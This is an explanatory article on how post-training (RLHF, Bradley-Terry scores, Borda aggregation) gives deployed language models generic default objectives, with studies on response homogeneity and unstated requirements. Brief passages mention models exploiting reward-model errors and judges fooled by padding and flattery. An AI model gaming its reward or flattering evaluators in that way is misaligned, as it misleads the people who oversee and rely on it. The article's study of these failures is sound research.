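# Default objectives in deployed language models and how they adapt to unclear or changing user goals

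## What a default objective is and three ways it can miss the user's goal

A language model is a program that predicts text, and post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Developers finish post-training before they know who will use the assistant or for what. Many requests make clear what a good reply would be. When a request doesn't, the assistant replies anyway, and its default objective is the goal it in effect pursues in that reply. Because a default has to suit many people at once, it can fit any one of them badly.

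Suppose three people each upload a draft and type "Give feedback on this draft". One faces a hostile seminar and wants the argument tested, another is over a word limit and wants the text shortened, and the third writes in a second language and wants the grammar fixed. The assistant gets the same request from each, and it gives all three much the same mild mix of advice, such as trimming a wordy passage, explaining a term, moving a paragraph and correcting two commas. The replies aren't bad, but they don't give any of the three users the help they wanted.

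The request comes from a scenario in *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a human-computer interaction paper. Mary, an invented researcher, sends it with a section of her paper and is advised to cut verbose passages, simplify jargon and clarify implementation details. An invented example isn't evidence, but the authors had a similar experience with their own introduction. A model suggested syntax edits, shorter sentences and a new order for the content, whereas an experienced colleague would have focused on the core argument.

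### In what sense a model has an objective

Lam and colleagues use "goal" to mean what a user is trying to achieve over some period of time. The user may not have stated it. The period matters because a writer who wants to delete an outdated name in the next minute may also want to write more clearly over the next few weeks. An objective is a system's working version of a goal, in a form that can guide or score its output. A default objective is what the model in effect aims for when the request and its context don't determine the objective. It usually isn't written down where the user could read it.

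Saying that a model has a default objective describes what its output fits, without claiming that the model has an aim of its own. An experiment in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) shows how to infer a default from output alone. Eleven models read short scenes in which one character comments on another's performance, such as a piano piece, that deserves between zero and three hearts. Each scene either described the speaker as wanting to be informative, kind, or both, or gave no goal. The model then chose among eight phrases that combine "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

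Zhao and Hawkins then compared the answers each model gave with no stated goal to those it gave under each stated goal. For seven of the eleven models, the closest match was "both", but GPT-4o's answers without a goal correlated at 0.99 with its "informative" answers and at only 0.62 with its "both" answers. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and choosing among eight phrases is very different from giving feedback on an essay, so the particular leanings may not carry over to current assistants. The method can still be applied to them. Two of the models that leaned towards "both" were base models, which have had no post-training, so some of a default probably comes from the text a model first learned from. When the researchers stated a goal and let models write freely, human judges preferred the reply written for that goal to one written for another about three times in four.

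### How post-training produces a default

A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a list of similar questions about Germany and Italy. Lambert (2025) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to show what post-training has to change. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in full the classic post-training recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

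OpenAI trained the assistant in three steps, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, about 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote good replies to some 13,000 sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, the labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 requests, which yields between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per request. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a reply and returns a single number, the score. In the last step, the assistant wrote replies to a further 31,000 requests, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations, because optimizing too hard for the score leads a model to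 exploit the reward model's errors.

A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the rankings to the scores. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two replies to the same request, the probability that a labeler prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The larger assumption is that each reply to a given request has one underlying strength, which is the same for every judge, and that people's choices reflect this strength with some random error. Under that assumption, disagreement between two people who want different things can't be distinguished from one person's indecision.

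In the draft example, suppose that the three writers are equally common and that labelers share their tastes. Each writer prefers the reply specialised for them, then the mixture, and ranks the two replies meant for the others equally last. The mixture then beats every specialised reply two times out of three, and any two specialised replies tie. The formula fits these results perfectly if the mixture scores about 0.7 points above the rest, so training pushes the assistant towards the mixture, even though it is nobody's first choice. A default can also be a specialised reply. If eight writers in ten wanted only the grammar fixed, the grammar reply would score highest, and the other two writers would get it as well. Both results are caused by hidden context, which is anything that affects which reply a person prefers but is missing from the reward model's input. The request is part of that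 input, so a user who types "fix the grammar" will get a reply fitted to those words.

Developers have since added written rules and checkable tasks to the recipe. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises its own replies against a list of principles, revises them, and then trains on the revisions. In checkable tasks, a program tests whether the answer to a sum is right or whether code runs. This avoids the need for a learned judge, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that padding and flattery can fool. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped to develop, used around a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 checkable prompts. Checkable tasks have since taken a much larger share of the computing, and several developers now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model.

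None of this solves the problem with the draft, because a program that can check a proof or run a test suite cannot check whether a writer wanted her argument attacked. For open-ended requests like hers, the default still has to come mainly from examples, preferences and written rules.

### Three sources of mismatch

The most familiar source is that users differ from one another. If the first of the three writers always wants an argument and the last always wants a proofreader, one reply cannot serve both. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To limit costs, they had only one labeler judge most comparisons, which made disagreements hard to detect. They also doubted that the average labeler's preference is always the right target. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) later showed that pooling comparisons ranks replies by their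 Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives, rather than by average benefit. The natural remedy is to adapt the model to the user, for example with a stored profile or a version fitted to a particular group.

A profile of a user's habits doesn't show what she wants today if she hasn't said. Suppose a writer who usually wants her argument tested uploads a draft the night before a deadline, when the argument is settled and she only needs typos caught. An assistant that relies on her profile will critique the argument instead, and a more detailed record of her habits will make it more confident that this is the feedback she wants.

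In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) call a request under-specified when it does not determine the user's goal. They note that people are often unable to state a goal in full, or sensibly unwilling to make the effort. OpenAI told its labelers to infer what the user had intended and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. The demonstrations and rankings therefore contain labelers' guesses about unstated goals, and the most ambiguous requests tend to drop out of the data. When a request is ambiguous, it helps if the model asks a question such as "Do you want comments on the argument, or a proofread?"

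Suppose the assistant asks the user what to change, and she answers that she wants only typos fixed. It corrects them. Reading the clean copy, she notices that the third section repeats the second, and now she wants the text shorter. Her goal has changed during the task, and an assistant that keeps to "typos only" will miss the new goal because it is following her earlier instruction. Asking more questions at the start would not have helped, because she did not yet want the text shorter. She needs an assistant that revises its working version of her goal as the evidence changes.

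In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that most methods for aligning AI systems with people treat preferences as static. They are mainly concerned with longer periods, in which people learn, reflect and take up new ways of life, and they accept the assumption as reasonable for short interactions. The draft suggests that the assumption can fail even within an afternoon. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning could not have taught the model to handle a user's change of mind, because each episode consisted of one request, one reply and one score.

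Tracking changes in the user's wishes, in turn, doesn't reveal what she leaves unsaid. If she never adds to her first five words, even a perfect record of her stated wishes contains only those words. The three sources of mismatch are also hard to tell apart from outside. A writer might give the mixed reply a thumbs-down because she has unusual tastes, because she left something out of her request, or because her goal has changed since she typed it. A developer can't tell from the rating alone which problem to fix.

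### The case for having a default

Defaults are necessary because any system that answers an incomplete request must fill the gap with something, and for most requests the gap is small. Herlihy and colleagues sampled 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and had a language model sort them. In a little over 23%, missing information made a good answer difficult. That is a large share, and the researchers suspect that novices leave out more than the fairly experienced users in the collection. Still, more than three quarters of the requests either included everything important or left out only details that a good answer didn't need.

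Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize preference-based training, also concede that a single score can be adequate in narrow settings. People buying groceries, planning a trip or checking mathematics homework usually know how to trade quality against cost or correctness against length, and a system can learn those trade-offs.

Pooled preferences also capture much that people share. In OpenAI's tests, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the unmodified GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and labelers who had produced none of the training data did so at about the same rate. A reward model trained on some labelers' choices predicted other labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers it was trained on. Both groups came through the same hiring firms, so these results are weak evidence about the wider public. Within that group, however, most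 of the preferences the reward model had learned were shared. All three writers would prefer the mild mixture to a base model's continuation of their essay.

Stating a goal in full also takes work. A user who had to specify audience, tone, length and depth before getting any comment on a draft might reasonably give up, and an assistant that asked for the same details would not reduce the work. Herlihy and colleagues place a long series of questions at the extreme of their range of possible responses, because it could recover the goal almost completely but would be unreasonable to put a user through. An immediate rough reply is often an easier way for users to discover what they wanted.

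A default objective also makes a model more predictable. Lam and colleagues note that earlier software that adapted to its users tended to leave them less in control and unsure what it would do next. Partly for that reason, they keep their own just-in-time objectives, which a system infers from the user's current work, visible and editable. A writer who knows that "Give feedback on this draft" brings a general mix of comments can learn to add "grammar only". She could not learn this if the same request brought a different kind of reply each time, depending on what the system had inferred about her. Predictability only helps, though, if she knows what she wants and thinks to say so. Lam and colleagues observe that users rarely override the default, partly because they find it hard to imagine what else the model could do.

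## Theory: what training on pooled preferences makes a model aim at

Since users rarely override the default, most of them receive whichever reply training has favoured. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores learned from human comparisons rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. This holds even when no set of scores can reproduce every comparison exactly, as one could for the three writers. Real disagreements are usually of this kind, and training then finds the scores that fit the data most closely.

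### Why the scores follow the Borda count

For one request with a fixed list of possible replies, each person assigns each reply a utility, a number for how much it is worth to them. The developer repeatedly draws two replies at random, shows them to a random person and records the choice, but not who made it or what they wanted. However many comparisons the developer collects, they can learn only the share of people who prefer one reply to the other. The same is true when one person's criteria change without being recorded. For example, someone might judge by accuracy in the morning and by tone in the afternoon.

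Training gives every reply y a score r(y) and adjusts the scores until the choices they predict match the recorded choices as closely as possible. At the best fit, nudging one reply's score up or down no longer improves the match. In symbols, for every reply y,

average over x of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(x)))) = average over x of P(y preferred to x)

where x runs through the whole list. The left side is the overall win rate that the scores predict for y. The right side is y's actual win rate, which is its Borda count. So the scores may get particular match-ups wrong, but they get each reply's overall win rate right.

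If a reply's comparison with itself counts as a tie, every reply is compared with the same list of replies. The same increasing function therefore converts each reply's score into its predicted win rate, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this short proof and traces its central equation to the mathematician Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later found the equation independently.

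The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn independently from a fixed pool, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. A real reward model learns from few comparisons per request, and a single network has to score the replies to every request, so its ranking only approximates the Borda ranking. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, but it inherits the same aggregation problem, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds that developers end up with a voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral between people's values.

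### A winner that is nobody's first choice

Call the writers' generic mixture of advice G. With three equal groups and the same rankings as before, G beats any specialised reply two times out of three, so its Borda count is 2/3. A specialised reply wins 1/3 of its comparisons with G and half of its comparisons with each of the other two specialised replies. Its Borda count is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3 = 4/9. (These averages leave out the tie of each reply with itself, which doesn't affect the order.)

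How far this lead moves the assistant depends on the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, and a weak penalty can turn a moderate lead in the comparisons into a near-certain default. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the earlier probability of each reply by exp(k × score), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker, and rescales the results to add up to one. G's score is about 0.7 higher than the others, so if all four replies start out equally likely, k = 1 raises G from 25% to 40%, and k = 10 raises it to 99.7%.

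Whether G is a good choice depends on how much people value each reply, but the Borda count uses only the order in which they rank the replies. Suppose that a writer's own specialised reply is worth 1 to her, the other two are worth 0, and G is worth 0.4 to everyone. G is then the best single reply, because giving every writer the same specialised reply yields an average of only 1/3. Giving each group its own reply would yield 1. The difference of 0.6 is lost because everyone gets the same reply, and no voting rule can recover it without information about who is asking.

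Now suppose G is worth only 0.3. Nobody's ranking changes, so if people choose in line with their rankings, the comparisons stay the same and training still favours G. But any specialised reply would now do better on average, at 1/3. This smaller loss is an aggregation error, because training on the comparisons favours G over a better single reply. A different way of collecting or combining preferences might correct it, but the larger loss from giving everyone the same answer only shrinks if the system can tell the groups apart.

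### When the comparisons mislead

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that Borda count and average utility rank replies identically when people's departures from the average behave like random noise, independent and equally spread for every reply. Differences in mood or attention might come close to this, but the writers' differences don't, because each group departs from the average in a consistent direction.

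When people consistently disagree, the Borda winner can be worse on average than a reply that most people prefer to it. In one of the paper's constructed cases, reply a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to everyone else. Reply b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and reply c is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer a to either alternative. Yet b gets the highest score, with a Borda count of 0.6 against 0.57 for a, because 90% of people prefer it to c.

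A better algorithm can't always solve this. Suppose reply a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1, so b is better on average. In another, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so b is worse on average. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so their comparison data are the same. Any method that uses only this data and ranks the replies correctly for one population will get the ranking wrong for the other.

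The researchers give the example of an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If those users supply most of the comparisons, training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for many students, but it means a few don't learn about aid that could help them pay for college.

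### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss with a ratio called distortion, which is the best average utility a model could achieve while treating everyone alike, divided by the average utility the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The ratio includes the loss from aggregating preferences badly but not the loss from giving everyone the same answer. When G is worth 0.4, distortion is therefore 1, even though each writer gets only 40% of the utility her own reply would give her. When G is worth 0.3, distortion is about 1.11.

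The researchers assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses between replies with some randomness, following a Bradley-Terry model based on their own utilities. The parameter β, which is the same for everyone, sets how reliably people pick the reply they value more. If someone picks a reply with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of cases, β is about 4.6.

This randomness helps because people choose almost at random when they barely care and more reliably when they care a lot, so the win rates carry some information about strength of feeling. With perfectly reliable choices, G would win even if it were worth only 0.01. With β at 4.6, G beats the specialised replies only if it is worth more than about 0.22, and in this example average utility can be lower than that of the best single reply by a factor of at most about 1.5.

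Pooled comparisons can still fail to show which reply has the highest average value. Suppose 2.3% of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority picks the special reply 99% of the time when it appears, while the majority rejects it only about 51% of the time, so every comparison in the pooled data comes out even. Yet the special reply is worth 2.34 times as much on average as any other. If the list of replies is long, no method will find it from these comparisons except by luck.

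Gölz and colleagues turn this construction into a general lower limit on distortion:

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

The limit applies to every method when each person supplies one comparison. With more comparisons, it still applies to most sensible methods, including standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, reaches the limit exactly, so no method can do better in the worst case. The table gives the worst-case distortion with unlimited data and β at about 4.6.

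| Method | Model may drift freely | Model must stay close to its earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least 2.34 | at least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | above 2.34, at most about 5.5 | can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the model writes. Suppose a popular reply appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the model almost never writes it and training can't change it enough to start. Training then favors one of two replies that the model does write, and their scores depend almost entirely on how often each beats the popular one. A reply that a tiny minority loves can score higher than a reply that is moderately useful to almost everyone. If the developer also draws the two replies in each pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion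 has no upper bound.

These bounds may overstate the problem a developer faces. In building InstructGPT, OpenAI had labelers rank the model's own replies, which should keep the compared replies fairly close to the ones the model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared replies match the model's. The bounds also describe the worst possible population, and real users may be much easier to serve.

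### Changing the voting rule

Nash learning looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of giving each reply a score. Without the limit on drift, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the rule implicit in RLHF with maximal lotteries.

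In one example, five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Under the Borda count, a colour gets a point each time someone ranks it above another, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. If green is removed, blue wins by three votes to two.

The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons per run. After RLHF, the model nearly always answered red when green was an option and blue when it wasn't. After training with an algorithm that approximates maximal lotteries, it answered blue in both cases. When the preferences formed a cycle, so that each colour beat one rival and lost to the other, the maximal-lotteries method produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary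 colour. These toy experiments, with only three one-word answers, confirm the theory but don't show how the method performs on an essay.

Whether blue is the better answer depends on how strongly people feel about each option, which nobody measured. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last, so if those two detest blue, red is better on average. Letting the outcome depend on whether green is an option is harder to defend, because nobody wants green. In practice, a model generates the losing replies and may produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of near-copies can change the scores. Borda also rewards dishonest rankings. The three people who like blue could make it win by claiming to like red least, which would give blue 6 points, green 5 and red 4.

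The three writers would still get G under other voting rules. A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a reply that beats every other, as G does. Some developers reduce several people's labels for a pair to a majority vote before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by the number of majority contests they win, and G wins all of its contests. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work in which standard RLHF also respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair, and other work that gets the same result by reweighting the training loss. A generic default can therefore follow from any rule, not just Borda, that chooses one winner for people who want different things but can all tolerate the same compromise.

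### Detecting that people disagree

A reward model could at least register disagreement, even if it can't resolve it. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for a bell curve, and another spreads probability over ten score levels. Training adjusts these ranges so that a random draw for the preferred reply tends to exceed a random draw for the rejected one. For the bell-curve version, the predicted probability that people prefer a to b is

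Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. More data won't necessarily shrink σ, because it represents differences in how people judge a reply and not a shortage of comparisons. The method also yields r², the share of all variation in scores that the requests and replies themselves account for. A low r² means that something missing from the data has a large influence on people's choices.

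The researchers tested the method in 2023 on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, using a public set of comparisons. Half of the comparisons favoured the more helpful reply and half the less harmful one, with no label to show the reward model which standard applied. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. With the ten-level version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop on the combined data shows that the method can detect a missing standard without a label for it.

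The researchers also tried to use this information. On 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful reply above a safe one in 25.1% of cases. The ten-level version did so in 32.1% of cases when the researchers compared average scores, and in 13.4% when they judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its range. With the second method, it picked the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train an assistant with any of these reward models.

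That kind of caution helps prevent harmful replies, but it could make a generic default more likely. A reply that delights one writer but is useless to the other two has a low lowest score, while G is tolerable to all three. A cautious reward model that estimated these ranges correctly would favour G even more strongly.

It may not be able to estimate them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of people requires rankings of at least three replies, not just pairwise choices. The writers' pairwise results, for example, would look the same if everyone slightly preferred G but chose erratically. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases. If everyone agreed and ranked the four replies with the same randomness, G would come first about 40% of the time, whereas in the three groups it never comes first. OpenAI collected longer rankings for InstructGPT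 but trained the reward model on pairs drawn from them.

### What the proofs say about a deployed model

The Borda theorem applies to each request separately, and the averaging covers only what the request and its context leave out. The averaging therefore has little effect when a writer types "proofread only".

The 2023 experiments produced some evidence of this by accident. When first trained on the original labels, the reward models learned which standard to apply from the prompt alone. They scored for harmlessness when a prompt was meant to provoke harmful behaviour, and for helpfulness when it was an ordinary question. To study hidden context, the researchers had to hide the standard by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite one.

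The missing context can also come from what a service knows about its users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to systems that can identify which groups a user belongs to, for instance from saved settings. The method learns one policy that can answer members of different groups differently, and each group gets a guarantee measured against the best single answer for that group. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) explores a related approach, in which a reward model infers a new person's tastes from a few of their earlier choices.

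If each writer's group were visible, all three could get their own replies and the full utility of 1. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the worst-case bound doesn't improve when the visible context is unrelated to what people want. For example, a record of a writer's habits can be unrelated to what she wants on a given day.

None of these theorems covers the written rules and checkable tasks that developers now use alongside comparisons. A checkable task has a right answer that doesn't depend on who is asking, so there is no disagreement to average. Written rules can override the Borda winner. If a rule requires the model to ask about the purpose of vague requests, the model may not give the generic reply. But someone still has to choose the rules and decide which takes priority when they conflict, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this is another way of aggregating preferences.

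The theory therefore predicts that a model will lean towards broadly acceptable replies, even ones few people would have chosen first, under three conditions: the request leaves its purpose open, the people who compared replies to it wanted different things, and their comparisons still weigh heavily in training. The proofs don't establish how strong this leaning is in a particular product, which depends on the mix of training methods and on labelers who were often guessing what users wanted. A bland reply isn't proof of pooling either, because the base model may already have favoured it, or a written rule may have required balance.

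## Measurements: what trained models favour when the request leaves it open

A reward model returns a score without a reason, so even its developer can't directly see what it rewards. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) present Obj-Disco, a program that searches for a short list of plain-language objectives, such as being concise, whose weighted combination comes close to reproducing the scores.

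### Recovering objectives from a training run

Obj-Disco needs checkpoints, which are copies of the assistant from successive points in its training. It builds its list one objective at a time:

1. Draw a random pool of prompts and collect every checkpoint's replies. Predict each reply's score from the objectives found so far, and keep the prompts where the predictions are furthest from the real scores on average.
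2. Show another language model how the replies to those prompts changed over training, along with the current list, and ask it to describe the main trend. These descriptions are the candidate objectives.
3. Have a language model rate the replies on each candidate, and select the one that most reduces the prediction error.
4. Check that a panel of judge models, given only the description, rates the replies in nearly the same way, and that the average rating follows a smooth curve over training. Discard the candidate if it fails either check.
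5. Repeat until the list is as long as the user wants.

The checkpoints help separate what training rewarded from the model's existing habits. The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, first on rewards they built from three known objectives and then on open reward models. From the open reward models, Obj-Disco recovered objectives that suit the task, such as conciseness for summaries and logic for code.

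To test a list, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on the list instead of the original reward. They then scored this copy and the normally trained model with the original reward, and divided the copy's average score by the other model's. The ratio passed 90% in every setting, which is the basis for their claim that Obj-Disco captures over 90% of reward behaviour.

That is a weaker result than explaining 90% of the reward model's judgements. Suppose replies average 8 points before training, 10 after training on the real reward and 9 after training on the list. The ratio is 90%, but the list has produced only half of the improvement. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding a constant to every score would change this ratio without changing the preferences. Two models can also earn the same score while behaving differently.

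The human checks address this last problem, and their results are more modest. Participants saw a reply from the normally trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They chose the reply from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a list that a language model had proposed in one go and 20.6% for the untrained model. In another study, participants saw examples that Obj-Disco had selected to illustrate an objective and tried to pick that objective out of four. They were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were selected at random, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

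Obj-Disco's most useful result may be the discovery of an unintended objective in an open reward model designed to promote helpfulness in conversation. In one trial, its list of objectives gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to longer replies, and 0.08 to being more permissive in discussing illegal or unethical acts. Over 34 trials, it found at least one such misaligned objective 58.8% of the time, according to a language-model judge, compared with 44.1% for a list of 15 objectives that the researchers wrote by hand. A developer who ran Obj-Disco once would therefore miss the problem about two times in five.

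These objectives describe how training changes replies on average over many prompts. A reward for specific practical advice doesn't determine whether a writer who asks for feedback will get comments on her argument or her grammar. Obj-Disco also requires the checkpoints and reward scores, which outsiders don't have for most commercial assistants, so they have to work from the replies.

### How alike open-ended replies are

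If an assistant has a strong default, its replies to the same open request should resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that each have many acceptable answers, and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers converted every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical.

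When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

Two replies to the same request share a topic, a language and often a format, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. Comparing a score of 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests therefore exaggerates how similar the ideas are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this effect using replies that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief,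 typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8. This is two to three times the rate for different ideas, a real excess but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested. The lowest similarities between different models are barely above what different ideas would produce.

Counting ideas avoids some of the problems with embeddings. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the replies and weavers in 13.6%. In the original replies, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%, so one answer dominated and the others were rare. Time was also among the least varied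 of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually repetitive or reflect what people write.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares how similar human and model answers are to the same prompts. Average similarity was 0.657 between human answers, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. The fairest comparison is between different people and different models, because sampling one model repeatedly is more like asking one person the same question many times. On that comparison the models' answers are still more alike, although in Basque the human answers were more uniform. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises work by Wenger and Kenett, who also found that models' answers were more alike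 than people's on standard creativity tests, even after allowing for similarities in how models structure their answers. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that models' ratings on a six-point scale were also less varied than people's.

Judging by these numbers, a user who dislikes a reply will probably get more variety by switching to another model than by pressing "regenerate", and more still by asking several people. Rewording the request helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable replies that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the labelling model could classify fewer of the replies to the reworded requests, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

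Similarity measures how strong a default is, but not whether it suits users. An assistant that attacked the argument of every draft would score as high as one that always gave the mild mixture.

### What models fill in when a prompt leaves something out

Researchers can find out what a default contains by removing a requirement from a prompt and checking whether the model still meets it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, did this for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each task from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of errors, and kept only those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt included 10 of the 20, in rotation, so that every requirement was sometimes stated and sometimes missing. A script or a language-model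 judge checked the output.

In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was highest, at 70.7%, for format requirements such as opening with a summary, and only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that formatting preferences are common enough for post-training to have built them in. That would fit a default made for the average user, since almost all users want readable text but only some travellers need a weather warning.

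Developers also include instructions for things the model would do anyway. Without being told to, models met 65.2% of the requirements that came from existing prompts. Deleting those requirements may not be safe, though. Models' reliability in meeting a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when it was unstated as when it was stated, so changing another part of the prompt can change the default.

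A new version of a model can also change its defaults. Between the May and August 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, replies became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. Across updates to GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. This weakens the argument that a default makes an assistant predictable. A writer who has learned what kind of reply "Give feedback on this draft" gets may have to learn it again after an update she wasn't told about.

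Models followed each requirement less reliably as the list grew, with a drop of up to 19%, so stating everything isn't a full solution. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may follow long lists better. But the requirements here were also easier to guess than many users' goals. A developer might plausibly want them for a whole application, whereas a writer's reason for uploading a draft can be specific to her and that occasion.

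### How widely people's preferences differ

A pooled default does much harm only if people want different things. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge the same pairs of open-ended replies, the raters often disagreed. Reward models matched human ratings less well on the replies they disagreed about, even when the replies were of similar quality overall.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on a larger scale in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and, for each one, chose among Llama's default reply and three others written to differ in values. For example, one reply to someone struggling with a loss might appeal to faith and another to secular advice. The values came from two dimensions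 that summarise much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular and rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

Within every country, people's choices varied widely around a balanced middle. The English replies of all 21 models tested were almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that covered only 41% of people's preferences. The models leaned the same way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The researchers wrote three of the replies on offer to bring out differences in values, so the survey shows that people disagree when given such a choice, but not how often such differences matter in ordinary use.

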